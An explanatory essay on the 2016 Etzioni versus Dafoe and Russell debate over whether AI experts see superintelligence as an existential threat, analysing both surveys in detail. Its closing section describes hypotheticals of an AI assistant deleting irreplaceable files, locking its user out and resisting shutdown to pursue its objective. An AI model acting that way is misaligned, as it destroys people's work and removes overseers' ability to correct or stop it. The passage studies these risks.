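# The 2016 debate between Oren Etzioni and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell on existential risk from AI

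## Background: the people, the book and the exchange

In 2016 three academics argued in MIT Technology Review over whether experts in artificial intelligence (AI) see it as a possible threat to humanity. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, opened the exchange on 20 September with *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked senior researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any person. Nearly everyone who answered picked "never" or a date more than 25 years away, and Etzioni concluded that superintelligence lay "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On 2 November Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about the threat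 from a question about when superintelligence would arrive. They added that his results agreed with those of the survey he was attacking, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had cited in his book *Superintelligence*.

The titles of the exchange are slightly misleading. Etzioni ended his article with a narrower claim than his headline, that the available data do not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. He also counted superintelligence's potential risk among the "many valid concerns about AI". Both pieces have also circulated under other titles, which appear in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, an entry by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. Etzioni's other title is *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, and the reply's is *Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.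 The change matters more for the reply, because a claim that "the experts" are worried needs evidence about the profession, beyond the two writers' own worry.

### Bostrom's book and the press

Etzioni used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

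In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom considers what would follow if people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines. It could design a better one still, and repeating this process could lead to what he and others call an intelligence explosion. He argues that such a machine could destroy humanity without being malicious. His reasoning, as summarized in a question-and-answer piece from the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, is that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Bostrom therefore wants work on controlling such systems to start long before anyone can build one, and his case does not depend on a forecast that they will arrive soon.

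The book sold far better than philosophical treatises usually do, and Motherboard called it a "surprise best-seller" in *Superintelligence and fear mongering*. Its theme reached the newspapers largely through statements by famous people, which Scientific American collected in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he was also concerned.

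Etzioni described the alarming headlines of the time as strongly influenced by "the work of one man", Bostrom. This is fair for some of them. He quoted a Guardian headline about children playing with a bomb, an image that comes from a passage by Bostrom, which the bioethics site BioEdge printed in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. Bostrom's influence on Hawking is harder to establish, since Hawking mentioned neither Bostrom nor the book in his remark to the BBC.

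### The participants

Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He ran it from 2013 until late 2022, according to his University of Washington faculty page, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*. He is now retired from his chair and writes a column on AI for the technology site GeekWire. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, described his debate on AI risk with the physicist Max Tegmark that October.

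Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve human interests. Russell and Norvig both answered Etzioni's survey. Norvig was among the respondents who gave their names, and Russell disclosed his answer in the reply.

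Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and the only one of the three from outside computer science. Surveys are a common research method in his field. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, then moved to Google DeepMind to work on the governance and safety of advanced AI systems.

### From Phoenix to the September article

Etzioni had taken a public position well before he had any survey to cite. In December 2014 his university publicised his essay under the heading *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. He accused Musk and Hawking of confusing intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also pointed out that AI could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test.

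That essay soon became evidence in a wider quarrel about what AI researchers believe. The technologist Ramez Naam quoted it in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on an economics blog, after observing that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. The blog Slate Star Codex responded with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of prominent people in the field who took the danger seriously. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, sided with Naam on the balance of opinion, observing that people who call AI no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". It mentioned Etzioni as a critic who had called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". By early 2016 each side had plenty of names and quotations, which showed that both views existed among experts but not how common either was.

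In February 2016 Bostrom spoke in Phoenix at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Vincent Conitzer, then a computer scientist at Duke University, gave a first-hand account of the reception in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He could remember no recent speaker at the conference who had caused as much controversy. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others asked for an open mind but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas.

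After the talk, Etzioni sat on a panel about unemployment caused by AI. He drew supportive laughter when he said that Bostrom's talk had been "blissfully devoid of any data". According to Conitzer, Etzioni immediately acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem, though he would later make data the test of the whole discussion. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University compared the talk to reacting to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately dwelling on all the ways to abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, and took it to imply both that some present worries will prove unfounded and that there are surely risks nobody has yet appreciated.

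Conitzer attributed the hostility mainly to the field's history. Early researchers had promised too much and lost their funding, and their successors had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science. He was not a neutral witness, since he held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation to which Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. But he was hardly a partisan of Bostrom, and he wrote within a few months of the event. His account makes it believable that many AI researchers in 2016 found the subject disreputable, but an account of one conference cannot show how many of them also thought the danger unreal.

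Within weeks Etzioni was collecting his own data. In early March AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to its Fellows, who are chosen for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. The timing suggests a link between the survey and the Phoenix talk, but this is a guess, because Etzioni does not mention Phoenix in his article. The answers came in over about a week, in the same month that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

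More than six months passed between the survey and the article. Etzioni's interview answers that year varied with the question. He told GeekWire that the idea of AI taking over "just has no foundation" and that existential risk was "way overblown". Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him more mildly calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years and more. These statements are hard to reconcile if they concern the size of the risk, but they fit together better if he was mainly objecting to its urgency, which is also how most of the September article reads.

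### The reply and Etzioni's response

Some of the exchange was personal. Etzioni had mocked Bostrom as an "actuarial philosopher", which he considered a contradiction in terms, and had printed a few of the Fellows' written comments. One anonymous Fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to describe him as the Donald Trump of AI. Etzioni published this comment seven weeks before the American presidential election, and BioEdge reprinted it. Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack "under the pretext of disputing his survey results", but did not mention Trump. Etzioni raised the comparison himself in a response that the magazine attached to their reply. He wrote that he should not have quoted it and had not meant to endorse it, and that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by e-mail. He did not address the broader charge that his article as a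 whole attacked Bostrom instead of his argument.

Russell himself had answered the survey with "more than 25 years", and Etzioni then used answers like his as evidence that experts saw no threat. Russell and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni had "completely misconstrued" Russell's response.

Etzioni's response is a single paragraph, and its tone is conciliatory. He declared himself delighted that the two sides agreed on three matters:

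- Everyone should refrain from ad hominem attacks.
- Scientists need to assess statements about the risk of AI on the basis of data, which he called the key point of his article.
- The media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work.

There was less agreement here than Etzioni suggested. Dafoe and Russell criticized the media for one particular error, the idea that the danger comes from a machine spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent, while Etzioni had complained in September about the alarm itself. They disagreed more about data. Dafoe and Russell cited survey figures and disputed Etzioni's reading of his own figures, but they never wrote that claims about risk must rest on such data. They faulted him for not addressing the reasoning in Bostrom's book, which they considered the source of the book's influence. Etzioni had conceded in September that surveys have "limited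 scientific value".

Etzioni also did not answer Dafoe and Russell's central objection, that his survey contained no question about a threat to humanity. He neither disputed this nor explained how an answer about timing could substitute for an answer about a threat. He attributed the remaining differences to "details" and "intricacies" and closed by saying that time would tell.

Etzioni also cited as evidence the White House report on AI, which he wrote had "allayed to some extent" concern about the media's treatment of Bostrom. A technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, had issued the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, three weeks earlier, in October 2016. The committee described the scenario of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control of the result.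 It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of experts in industry, that AI with general, human-like abilities was at least decades away, and it judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

That supported Etzioni on timing and urgency, but the committee did not say the long-term risk was unreal. It reasoned that the government should do much the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI systems already posed, and invest in research on more distant capabilities and how to manage them. Dafoe and Russell could have accepted the call for research without retracting anything in their reply.

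## What the two surveys asked and what they found

Bostrom conducted the survey he cited in his book with Vincent Müller, a philosopher who held posts at Oxford and at a college in Thessaloniki. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they approached 549 people in four groups, starting in November 2012, and received 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. About three years later, Etzioni put a single question to 193 AAAI Fellows. The two sets of answers are compatible on dates, as Dafoe and Russell said, but less so on how many experts answered "never".

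### The Müller–Bostrom survey

The four groups had little in common:

- **PT-AI:** 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. They were mostly theorists, and 43 of them answered (49%).
- **AGI:** 111 participants in two Oxford conferences of December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's. Most did technical work and wanted the field to pursue this goal directly. 72 answered (65%).
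- **EETN:** about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. 26 answered (10%).
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers. 29 answered (29%).

A few people belonged to more than one group. They received one invitation but counted in each of their groups, so 170 may slightly overstate the number of people who answered.

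Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because existing terms such as "singularity" might have associated the questionnaire with one camp. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that "most" was vague, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people have. Some respondents had noticed the problem, including one who suggests in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a web page of participants' remarks, that machines might already meet the definition, depending on how one divides work into professions.

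The questionnaire began by asking which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would involve before they predicted a date. Three further questions produced the figures that became famous:

- **Dates:** Assuming that science continues without major disruption, by what year would the chance of HLMI be 10%, 50% and 90%? Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".
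- **The step to superintelligence:** Assuming that HLMI exists, how likely is it that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30 years?
- **Impact:** Assuming that HLMI exists, how good or bad would its overall effect on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes.

| | TOP100 (29 answers) | All respondents (170 answers) |
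|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median chance) | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median chance) | 50% | 75% |
| Impact extremely good (mean chance) | 20% | 24% |
| Impact on balance good (mean chance) | 40% | 28% |
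| Impact more or less neutral (mean chance) | 19% | 17% |
| Impact on balance bad (mean chance) | 13% | 13% |
| Impact extremely bad, an existential catastrophe (mean chance) | 8% | 18% |

The mean year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2081 in the whole sample, 41 years after the median, or middle answer. The mean was later because some people gave very late dates, which affect the median much less, and nobody could give a date before 2012 to balance them.

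The right-hand column of the table, which combines the four groups, does not represent the profession well. AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers and expected HLMI soonest, with a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance, compared with 2048, 2050 and 2050 in the other groups. They also put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 90%, against 50% in TOP100. The TOP100 column is better for a dispute about what leading researchers believe, though it reflects the answers of 29 people. Some confusion about this group may come from AI Impacts' summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which repeats the combined dates in the TOP100 row and so makes that group's 50% date ten years too early.

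Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the survey. They had some reason to worry, since Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". So they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal e-mail to respond.

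Three of the 28 eventually answered. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their group did, and their 50% dates averaged 2025. The one from PT-AI gave dates later than the group's medians but earlier than its means. The paper's figures for this person's 50% date imply 2083 on one comparison and 2103 on the other, so one of them is probably a misprint. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that the missing people expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was too small to judge confidently. These answers are hardly evidence, since the other 25 people still did not respond, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the survey was especially likely to be among them.

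Sceptics did take part, however. Dietterich, who would later question Bostrom in Phoenix, wrote that he saw no incentive for anyone to create HLMI with broad powers to act. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke objected that the later questions forced "non-believers" to assume that HLMI would exist, which he thought would make their answers hard to interpret. Mark Bishop suspected that the sample would be too optimistic unless it included a broad range of engineers working in AI. Russell also left a signed comment, so he answered both this survey and Etzioni's.

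### The Etzioni survey

Etzioni's question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 193 Fellows, 80 answered, a response rate of 41%. Etzioni published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
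| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

The Fellows probably picked one of the four answers from a list, since Russell gave his own answer as "more than 25 years". AI Impacts leaves open the possibility that they entered numbers, which Etzioni then grouped.

Etzioni's survey had a better sample of senior researchers than any group in the Müller–Bostrom survey. It had almost three times as many answers as TOP100 and a higher response rate, and it did not include a conference audience. Forty-four Fellows gave their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the Turing Award winner Ed Feigenbaum. But Etzioni did not check whether the 113 Fellows who did not answer differed from those who did.

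Etzioni's question was much cruder. The answer "more than 25 years" covered both 2045 and the year 3000. One Fellow commented "Centuries most likely. But not never", but a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have had to choose the same answer. Etzioni also didn't ask for probabilities. A Fellow who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2035 and one who saw no chance of it before 2100 would presumably both have answered "more than 25 years".

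In both surveys, respondents also learned of a connection with Bostrom, which may have influenced those who already had an opinion of him. Etzioni named him in the question, a few weeks after Bostrom's controversial appearance at the conference of the Fellows' society. Müller and Bostrom avoided loaded terms in their questions, but they told the TOP100 group in their letter that the results would go into a book with "Dangers" in its title.

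### Etzioni's complaints about the earlier survey

Etzioni objected that the data in Bostrom's book came from groups such as conference participants and the members of a Greek association. He also said that Bostrom did not report the response rates or the wording of the questions, and did not account for his reliance on data collected in Greece.

Etzioni's complaint about the conferences is sound, and he could have made it more strongly. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. But he named the Thessaloniki conference, whose participants, according to Müller and Bostrom, were often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. He did not mention the Oxford conferences, where the enthusiasts were, or TOP100, which was the obvious group to compare with AAAI Fellows and has its own row in Bostrom's table.

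Dafoe and Russell made the opposite omission when they wrote that Bostrom had surveyed "the top 100 most cited AI researchers", without adding that only 29 of them had answered or that the other 141 answers came from elsewhere. A reader of both articles could easily think they described different surveys.

The Greek data did little to weaken Etzioni's case. The Greek association supplied 26 answers, about 15% of the total, and its members gave later dates than the sample as a whole: 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2093 for a 90% chance. Without their answers, both combined medians would have stayed the same or moved earlier. The Thessaloniki conference took place in Greece, but Müller and Bostrom questioned its participants online a year later. A better objection to the Greek group is that only one member in ten answered. Müller and Bostrom also had to reach the members through a mailing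 list and could not tell who had replied.

The complaints about response rates and wording do not hold for the published paper, which gives the response rate for every group and reproduces the questionnaire and an invitation letter. They are more justified for the main text of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom (2014) labels the groups only with abbreviations and gives no response rates. He does quote the definition of HLMI word for word, though, along with the condition that science continues without major disruption.

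Bostrom had also anticipated much of the criticism. He wrote that the samples were small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population", and that the surveys do not support any strong conclusion. He thought respondents had underestimated the chance that HLMI would arrive late. Their combined answers imply a 10% chance that it will not exist by 2075, and Bostrom considered 10% too low even for 2100. Etzioni mentioned none of this, so his readers might reasonably have supposed that Bostrom endorsed the dates.

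### Whether the results conflict

The TOP100 respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, and they expected superintelligence to come later. Most of them should therefore have answered Etzioni's March 2016 question with "more than 25 years", which meant after March 2041.

A rough calculation makes this more precise. Take an imaginary researcher whose opinions are exactly the TOP100 medians. This person puts the chance of HLMI by 2041 below 50%. Any HLMI that appears between 2016 and 2041 leaves at most 25 years for the step to superintelligence, and the researcher gives that step only a 50% chance even within 30 years. The chance of superintelligence by 2041 is therefore below

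$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

A respondent with the whole sample's median answers would put the chance of HLMI by 2041 at just over 50% and the chance of the further step within 30 years at 75%, so the chance of both by 2041 is at most a little under 40%. Both hypothetical respondents would choose "more than 25 years". Etzioni's definition makes that answer even more natural, because it covers practically every field, while Müller and Bostrom asked only about most professions.

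Adding the medians in this way gives only a rough estimate, because the person with the middle date for HLMI may not be the one with the middle estimate of the wait for superintelligence. Suppose three people expect HLMI in 2030, 2050 and 2090, and superintelligence 50, 5 and 10 years after that. The median date for HLMI is 2050 and the median wait is 10 years, which gives 2060. But the three people expect superintelligence in 2080, 2055 and 2100, so the median date is 2080. The calculation also assumes that the wait does not depend on when HLMI arrives, whereas people who expect HLMI soon may well expect superintelligence to follow quickly. The TOP100 result leaves enough room for error that this hardly matters, though the result for the whole sample leaves less.

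Dafoe and Russell wrote that a "detailed analysis" showed Etzioni's results to be "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's. They compared the two surveys only briefly in their article, writing that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had given dates more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level intelligence.

Whether this is true depends on the starting year and on which respondents Dafoe and Russell meant. If the 25 years start in 2013, they end in 2038, and the claim holds for the whole sample because the median date was 2040 and leaves out seven more people who ticked "never" for the 50% chance. But Etzioni counted from 2016, so his 25 years ended in 2041. At least half of the people who gave a date said 2040 or earlier, so the published medians do not support "more than half" for the whole sample from that starting year. For the TOP100 group, the median was 2050, so the claim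 is correct from either starting year. Dafoe and Russell had just been discussing that group and probably meant it.

The word "entirely" is harder to defend because of the people who answered "never". A quarter of the Fellows gave that answer. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, 1.2% of respondents answered "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, 4.1% for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance. The 16.5% measures something different from Etzioni's figure, despite being fairly close to it. A person who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing should answer "never" for the 90% chance. The 4.1% who thought HLMI would never become 50% likely are a closer match for the Fellows who thought superintelligence would never come, and they are a much smaller share than a quarter.

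Some of the gap comes from the difference between the two targets. Someone can consistently believe that machines will do most jobs as well as a typical person but never far exceed the best human minds in wisdom and social skills. The choice of respondents probably matters too, since the Müller–Bostrom percentages include the many AGI participants. The 4.1% may also be too low. Nearly 18% of respondents, about 30 people, had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the opening question. Taken literally, that answer implies "never" for all three probabilities, yet only two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance. Müller and Bostrom do not comment on the discrepancy.

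Dafoe and Russell also overstated what the other Fellows believed. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". Sixty of the 80 Fellows had not answered "never", which is a weaker opinion than calling it inevitable.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who put the HLMI question to a larger group of experts in early 2017, criticised both surveys in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He objected to the large share of AGI participants in the Müller–Bostrom sample, because people who work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. He called Etzioni's question "rather ambiguous" and considered its answers too coarse to support many conclusions. He thought the two sets of results were difficult to compare, but noted that they look similar if one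 equates Etzioni's question with Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90% chance of HLMI.

Etzioni's results fit the answers to the 90% question fairly well. The median dates for a 90% chance, 2070 in TOP100 and 2075 overall, are far later than 2041, and the shares answering "never" are within nine percentage points of each other. But Etzioni didn't ask the Fellows for the date by which they would be 90% sure. If they gave the date by which they thought superintelligence was more likely than not, the 50% question is the right comparison, and the disagreement over "never" remains.

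## Whether a distant date means there is no threat

Etzioni asked the Fellows for a date and then used their answers as evidence about danger. His argument has three steps:

1. 92.5% of the Fellows who answered chose "more than 25 years" or "never".
2. For these Fellows, superintelligence is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. So few experts believe that AI is a threat to humanity.

The conclusion comes from the article's headline and subtitle. It follows only if people who expect superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon do not regard it as a threat, a premise Etzioni neither stated nor defended. He also chose the horizon, and his question did not include any indication that "more than 25 years" would count as unforeseeable.

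The argument works without the extra premise for the 20 Fellows who answered "never", because someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist has no reason to fear it. It needs the premise for the 54 who answered "more than 25 years". Without it, the survey shows only that about a quarter of the respondents saw no threat from superintelligence, and the opinions of the rest are unknown. Even the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years may have welcomed it.

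### Expecting it late and worrying anyway

A person can believe that superintelligence is distant and still worry about it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried, and Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell listed others who had pointed to the risks, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, and knew of none who had called superintelligence imminent. These examples do not show how many of the 54 Fellows who gave that answer were also worried, and Dafoe and Russell could only presume that many were.

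Müller and Bostrom describe a much older poll that asked about danger directly. In 1972, Donald Michie, a well-known AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. When he asked how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence, the most common answer he reported was more than 50 years. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The poll illustrates why a survey needs to ask about both timing and risk, although Michie's short summary does not show whether the people who expected a long wait were the ones who saw a risk.

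### How early to start

Dafoe and Russell also objected that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Two advocates of research on AI risk had already drawn a comparison with climate change in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, but wanted work to begin anyway because they thought that making such systems safe, like managing climate change, would take several decades of research and coordination.

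Russell developed this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on when the danger will arrive and how long it takes to prepare. If superintelligence arrives in 2066 and safeguards take 20 years to develop, the work can start as late as 2046, but if they take 50 years, it should have started in 2016.

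Etzioni's survey is evidence only about when superintelligence will arrive. Neither side had good evidence about how long preparation would take, and "several decades" is a guess about research that nobody has finished. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections to concern about AI, Yampolskiy (2021) responds to the objection that superintelligence is too far away by observing that safety might take even longer to achieve, and that superintelligence might arrive earlier than expected. Both are real possibilities, but they aren't enough to determine how much to spend on the problem now.

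The climate comparison refutes the rule that people can ignore anything more than 25 years away, but it proves little else. In 2016 the planet was already warming, and scientists understood the basic physics. Nobody had a comparable theory of superintelligent machines, so it was much harder to know which early measures would help.

### Etzioni's better argument

Etzioni had a more defensible position, which was that a distant danger can be a legitimate concern without being urgent. He expressed this more clearly in his interview with Carmichael than in his article. His main evidence that the danger was distant was the weakness of AI at the time. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam, and none of the 8,000 teams that entered scored above 60%, even though the test contained only the multiple-choice questions. He also argued that superhuman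 performance on narrow tasks such as Go does not carry over to a broad range of tasks.

This suggests a reasonable case for waiting. Researchers who can't write a program that passes a school exam may know too little about superintelligent machines to make them safe, and they could work instead on problems that AI already causes. The survey supports this argument, because a late date is a reason for less urgency. But the argument works only if safety work will be quick or can't usefully start yet. Its conclusion is also about priorities, so it could be right even if experts see a serious threat.

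In a 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's well-known comparison of work on preventing evil AI to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are investing heavily in more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a fair correction, but it leaves open how much useful work researchers could do before they know how the more capable AI will be designed.

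In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute used the exchange as an example of a dispute about priorities. He summarises Etzioni as arguing that superintelligence is unlikely within 25 years and "thus not worth current attention". This is harsher than what Etzioni wrote, since he had called the potential risk a valid concern. Baum suggests that some measures would improve both present AI and superintelligence, so people do not always have to choose between them. Dafoe and Russell did not make this argument, though the White House committee had reasoned similarly in October 2016. It helps only as far as the two kinds of work overlap, and neither side in the exchange estimated how far that is.

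### The 15% claim

Dafoe and Russell argued that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about a threat. They wrote that more than half of his top-cited respondents put the probability of an "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at 15% or more, which Dafoe and Russell called "substantial". This is their only numerical evidence that other experts saw a danger.

The claim is about the TOP100 group, so "more than half" means at least 15 of 29 people. Müller and Bostrom's paper can't confirm it, because they published only averages for this question. The group's average was 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad", or 21% together. The average would be 21% if all 29 people said 21%, but also if only three gave 15% or more, with those three saying about 80% and the other 26 saying 14%. Neither pattern is likely, but the averages alone don't show how many people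 gave 15% or more.

Dafoe and Russell presumably used the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom had said they would put online, but PT-AI's results page now refers readers to the paper. The claim is plausible, since a group that averages 21% could easily have a median of 15% or more, but it is unconfirmed.

Even if Dafoe and Russell's claim about a majority is correct, it supports less than they needed. Their article is about existential risk, but "on balance bad" could describe a world with mass unemployment and no danger of extinction. A respondent who gave 15% to that outcome and 0% to existential catastrophe would count towards their majority. On average, the 29 respondents gave 8% to existential catastrophe and 60% to the two good outcomes together.

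The answers also assume that HLMI will exist, which matters little for someone who thinks it likely. A researcher who is 90% sure that it will exist, and who then gives catastrophe an 8% chance, puts the overall chance at

$$0.9 \times 0.08 = 0.072,$$

or about 7%. For someone who thinks HLMI is almost impossible, the overall chance is close to zero, whatever that person wrote in answer to the question.

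Dafoe and Russell could have quoted a more alarming number from Müller and Bostrom's abstract, which puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, the average for all 170 answers. The AGI participants raised that average. Their mean estimate for catastrophe alone was 24%, compared with 8% in TOP100 and 6% in the Greek group. Müller and Bostrom attribute this to a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups and count the AGI participants as theoretical, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the vast majority of those participants do technical work. A difference in outlook seems a better explanation, since the AGI group also expected HLMI soonest.

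None of this makes 8% a reassuring number. People would not board an aircraft with an 8% chance of crashing, and here the accident would be the end of humanity or something comparable. The subtitle's claim that few experts believe AI is a threat is hard to reconcile with it, at least for this small group. It is less clear that the group was "worried". A person can give catastrophe an 8% chance and still worry more about other things, and when researchers in a later survey said what worried them most about AI, existential fears were a small part of the answers, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

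The title "Yes, We Are Worried" is therefore accurate if "we" means Dafoe, Russell and the people who agree with them, but 29 answers to a different question cannot show that AI experts in general are worried. Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) found "rather little consensus" among experts on superintelligence, which fits neither side's headline.

### Whether a dangerous machine needs a will of its own

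The argument about surveys reflected a deeper disagreement about how a machine could become dangerous. Etzioni had argued since 2014 that the fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy, and he makes the argument most fully in his 2017 lecture. He treats the two as independent. His examples include teenagers drinking on a Saturday night, who have plenty of autonomy but little intelligence, and AlphaGo, which is highly skilled at Go but can decide only its next move. A computer virus is unintelligent but dangerous because it spreads by itself. Etzioni concludes that people should worry about autonomy, particularly in weapons, and that an intelligent machine without autonomy is a tool.

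Dafoe and Russell attributed the danger to a powerful optimiser, a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve its objective. If the people who wrote the objective left out something they care about, nothing in the objective makes the system protect it. The more capable the system is, the harder its actions are to predict and reverse. They credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

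In an example from his lecture, Etzioni imagines telling a computer assistant to reduce the space in use on his hard drive. The assistant does exactly as told by deleting a funding proposal, all its copies, and a 15-gigabyte dataset that took him years to assemble and that he had never backed up.

Suppose the assistant in the example has the objective of freeing as much space as possible. Clearing temporary files frees 2 gigabytes, and deleting the dataset frees another 15. Because the objective counts only free space, deleting the dataset scores 15 points more than keeping it, and the years of work don't affect the score. Etzioni could add a rule against deleting datasets, but the assistant would still delete the proposal. To be safe, he would have to list everything he values or find some other way to make the assistant take it into account.

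Now suppose the assistant is much more capable and can predict that Etzioni will switch it off after the first deletion, with most of the drive still full. A plan that begins by locking him out frees more space, so it scores higher. The assistant did not choose its own goal, does not want to live and has nothing against Etzioni. Russell gives the same reason in 2019 for doubting that people could always switch off a superintelligent machine. The machine would resist because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

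A machine does not need to invent its own goals to be dangerous, so Etzioni's distinction does not address the argument he was criticising. The distinction still has some merit, because an assistant that can only recommend deletions, and must wait for a person to approve them, can do much less harm. But this protection depends on people keeping capable systems restricted even when more freedom would make them more useful. Etzioni proposed an "impregnable" off switch for every AI system, but if Russell is right, building one for a machine more intelligent than its owner is a large part of the safety problem.

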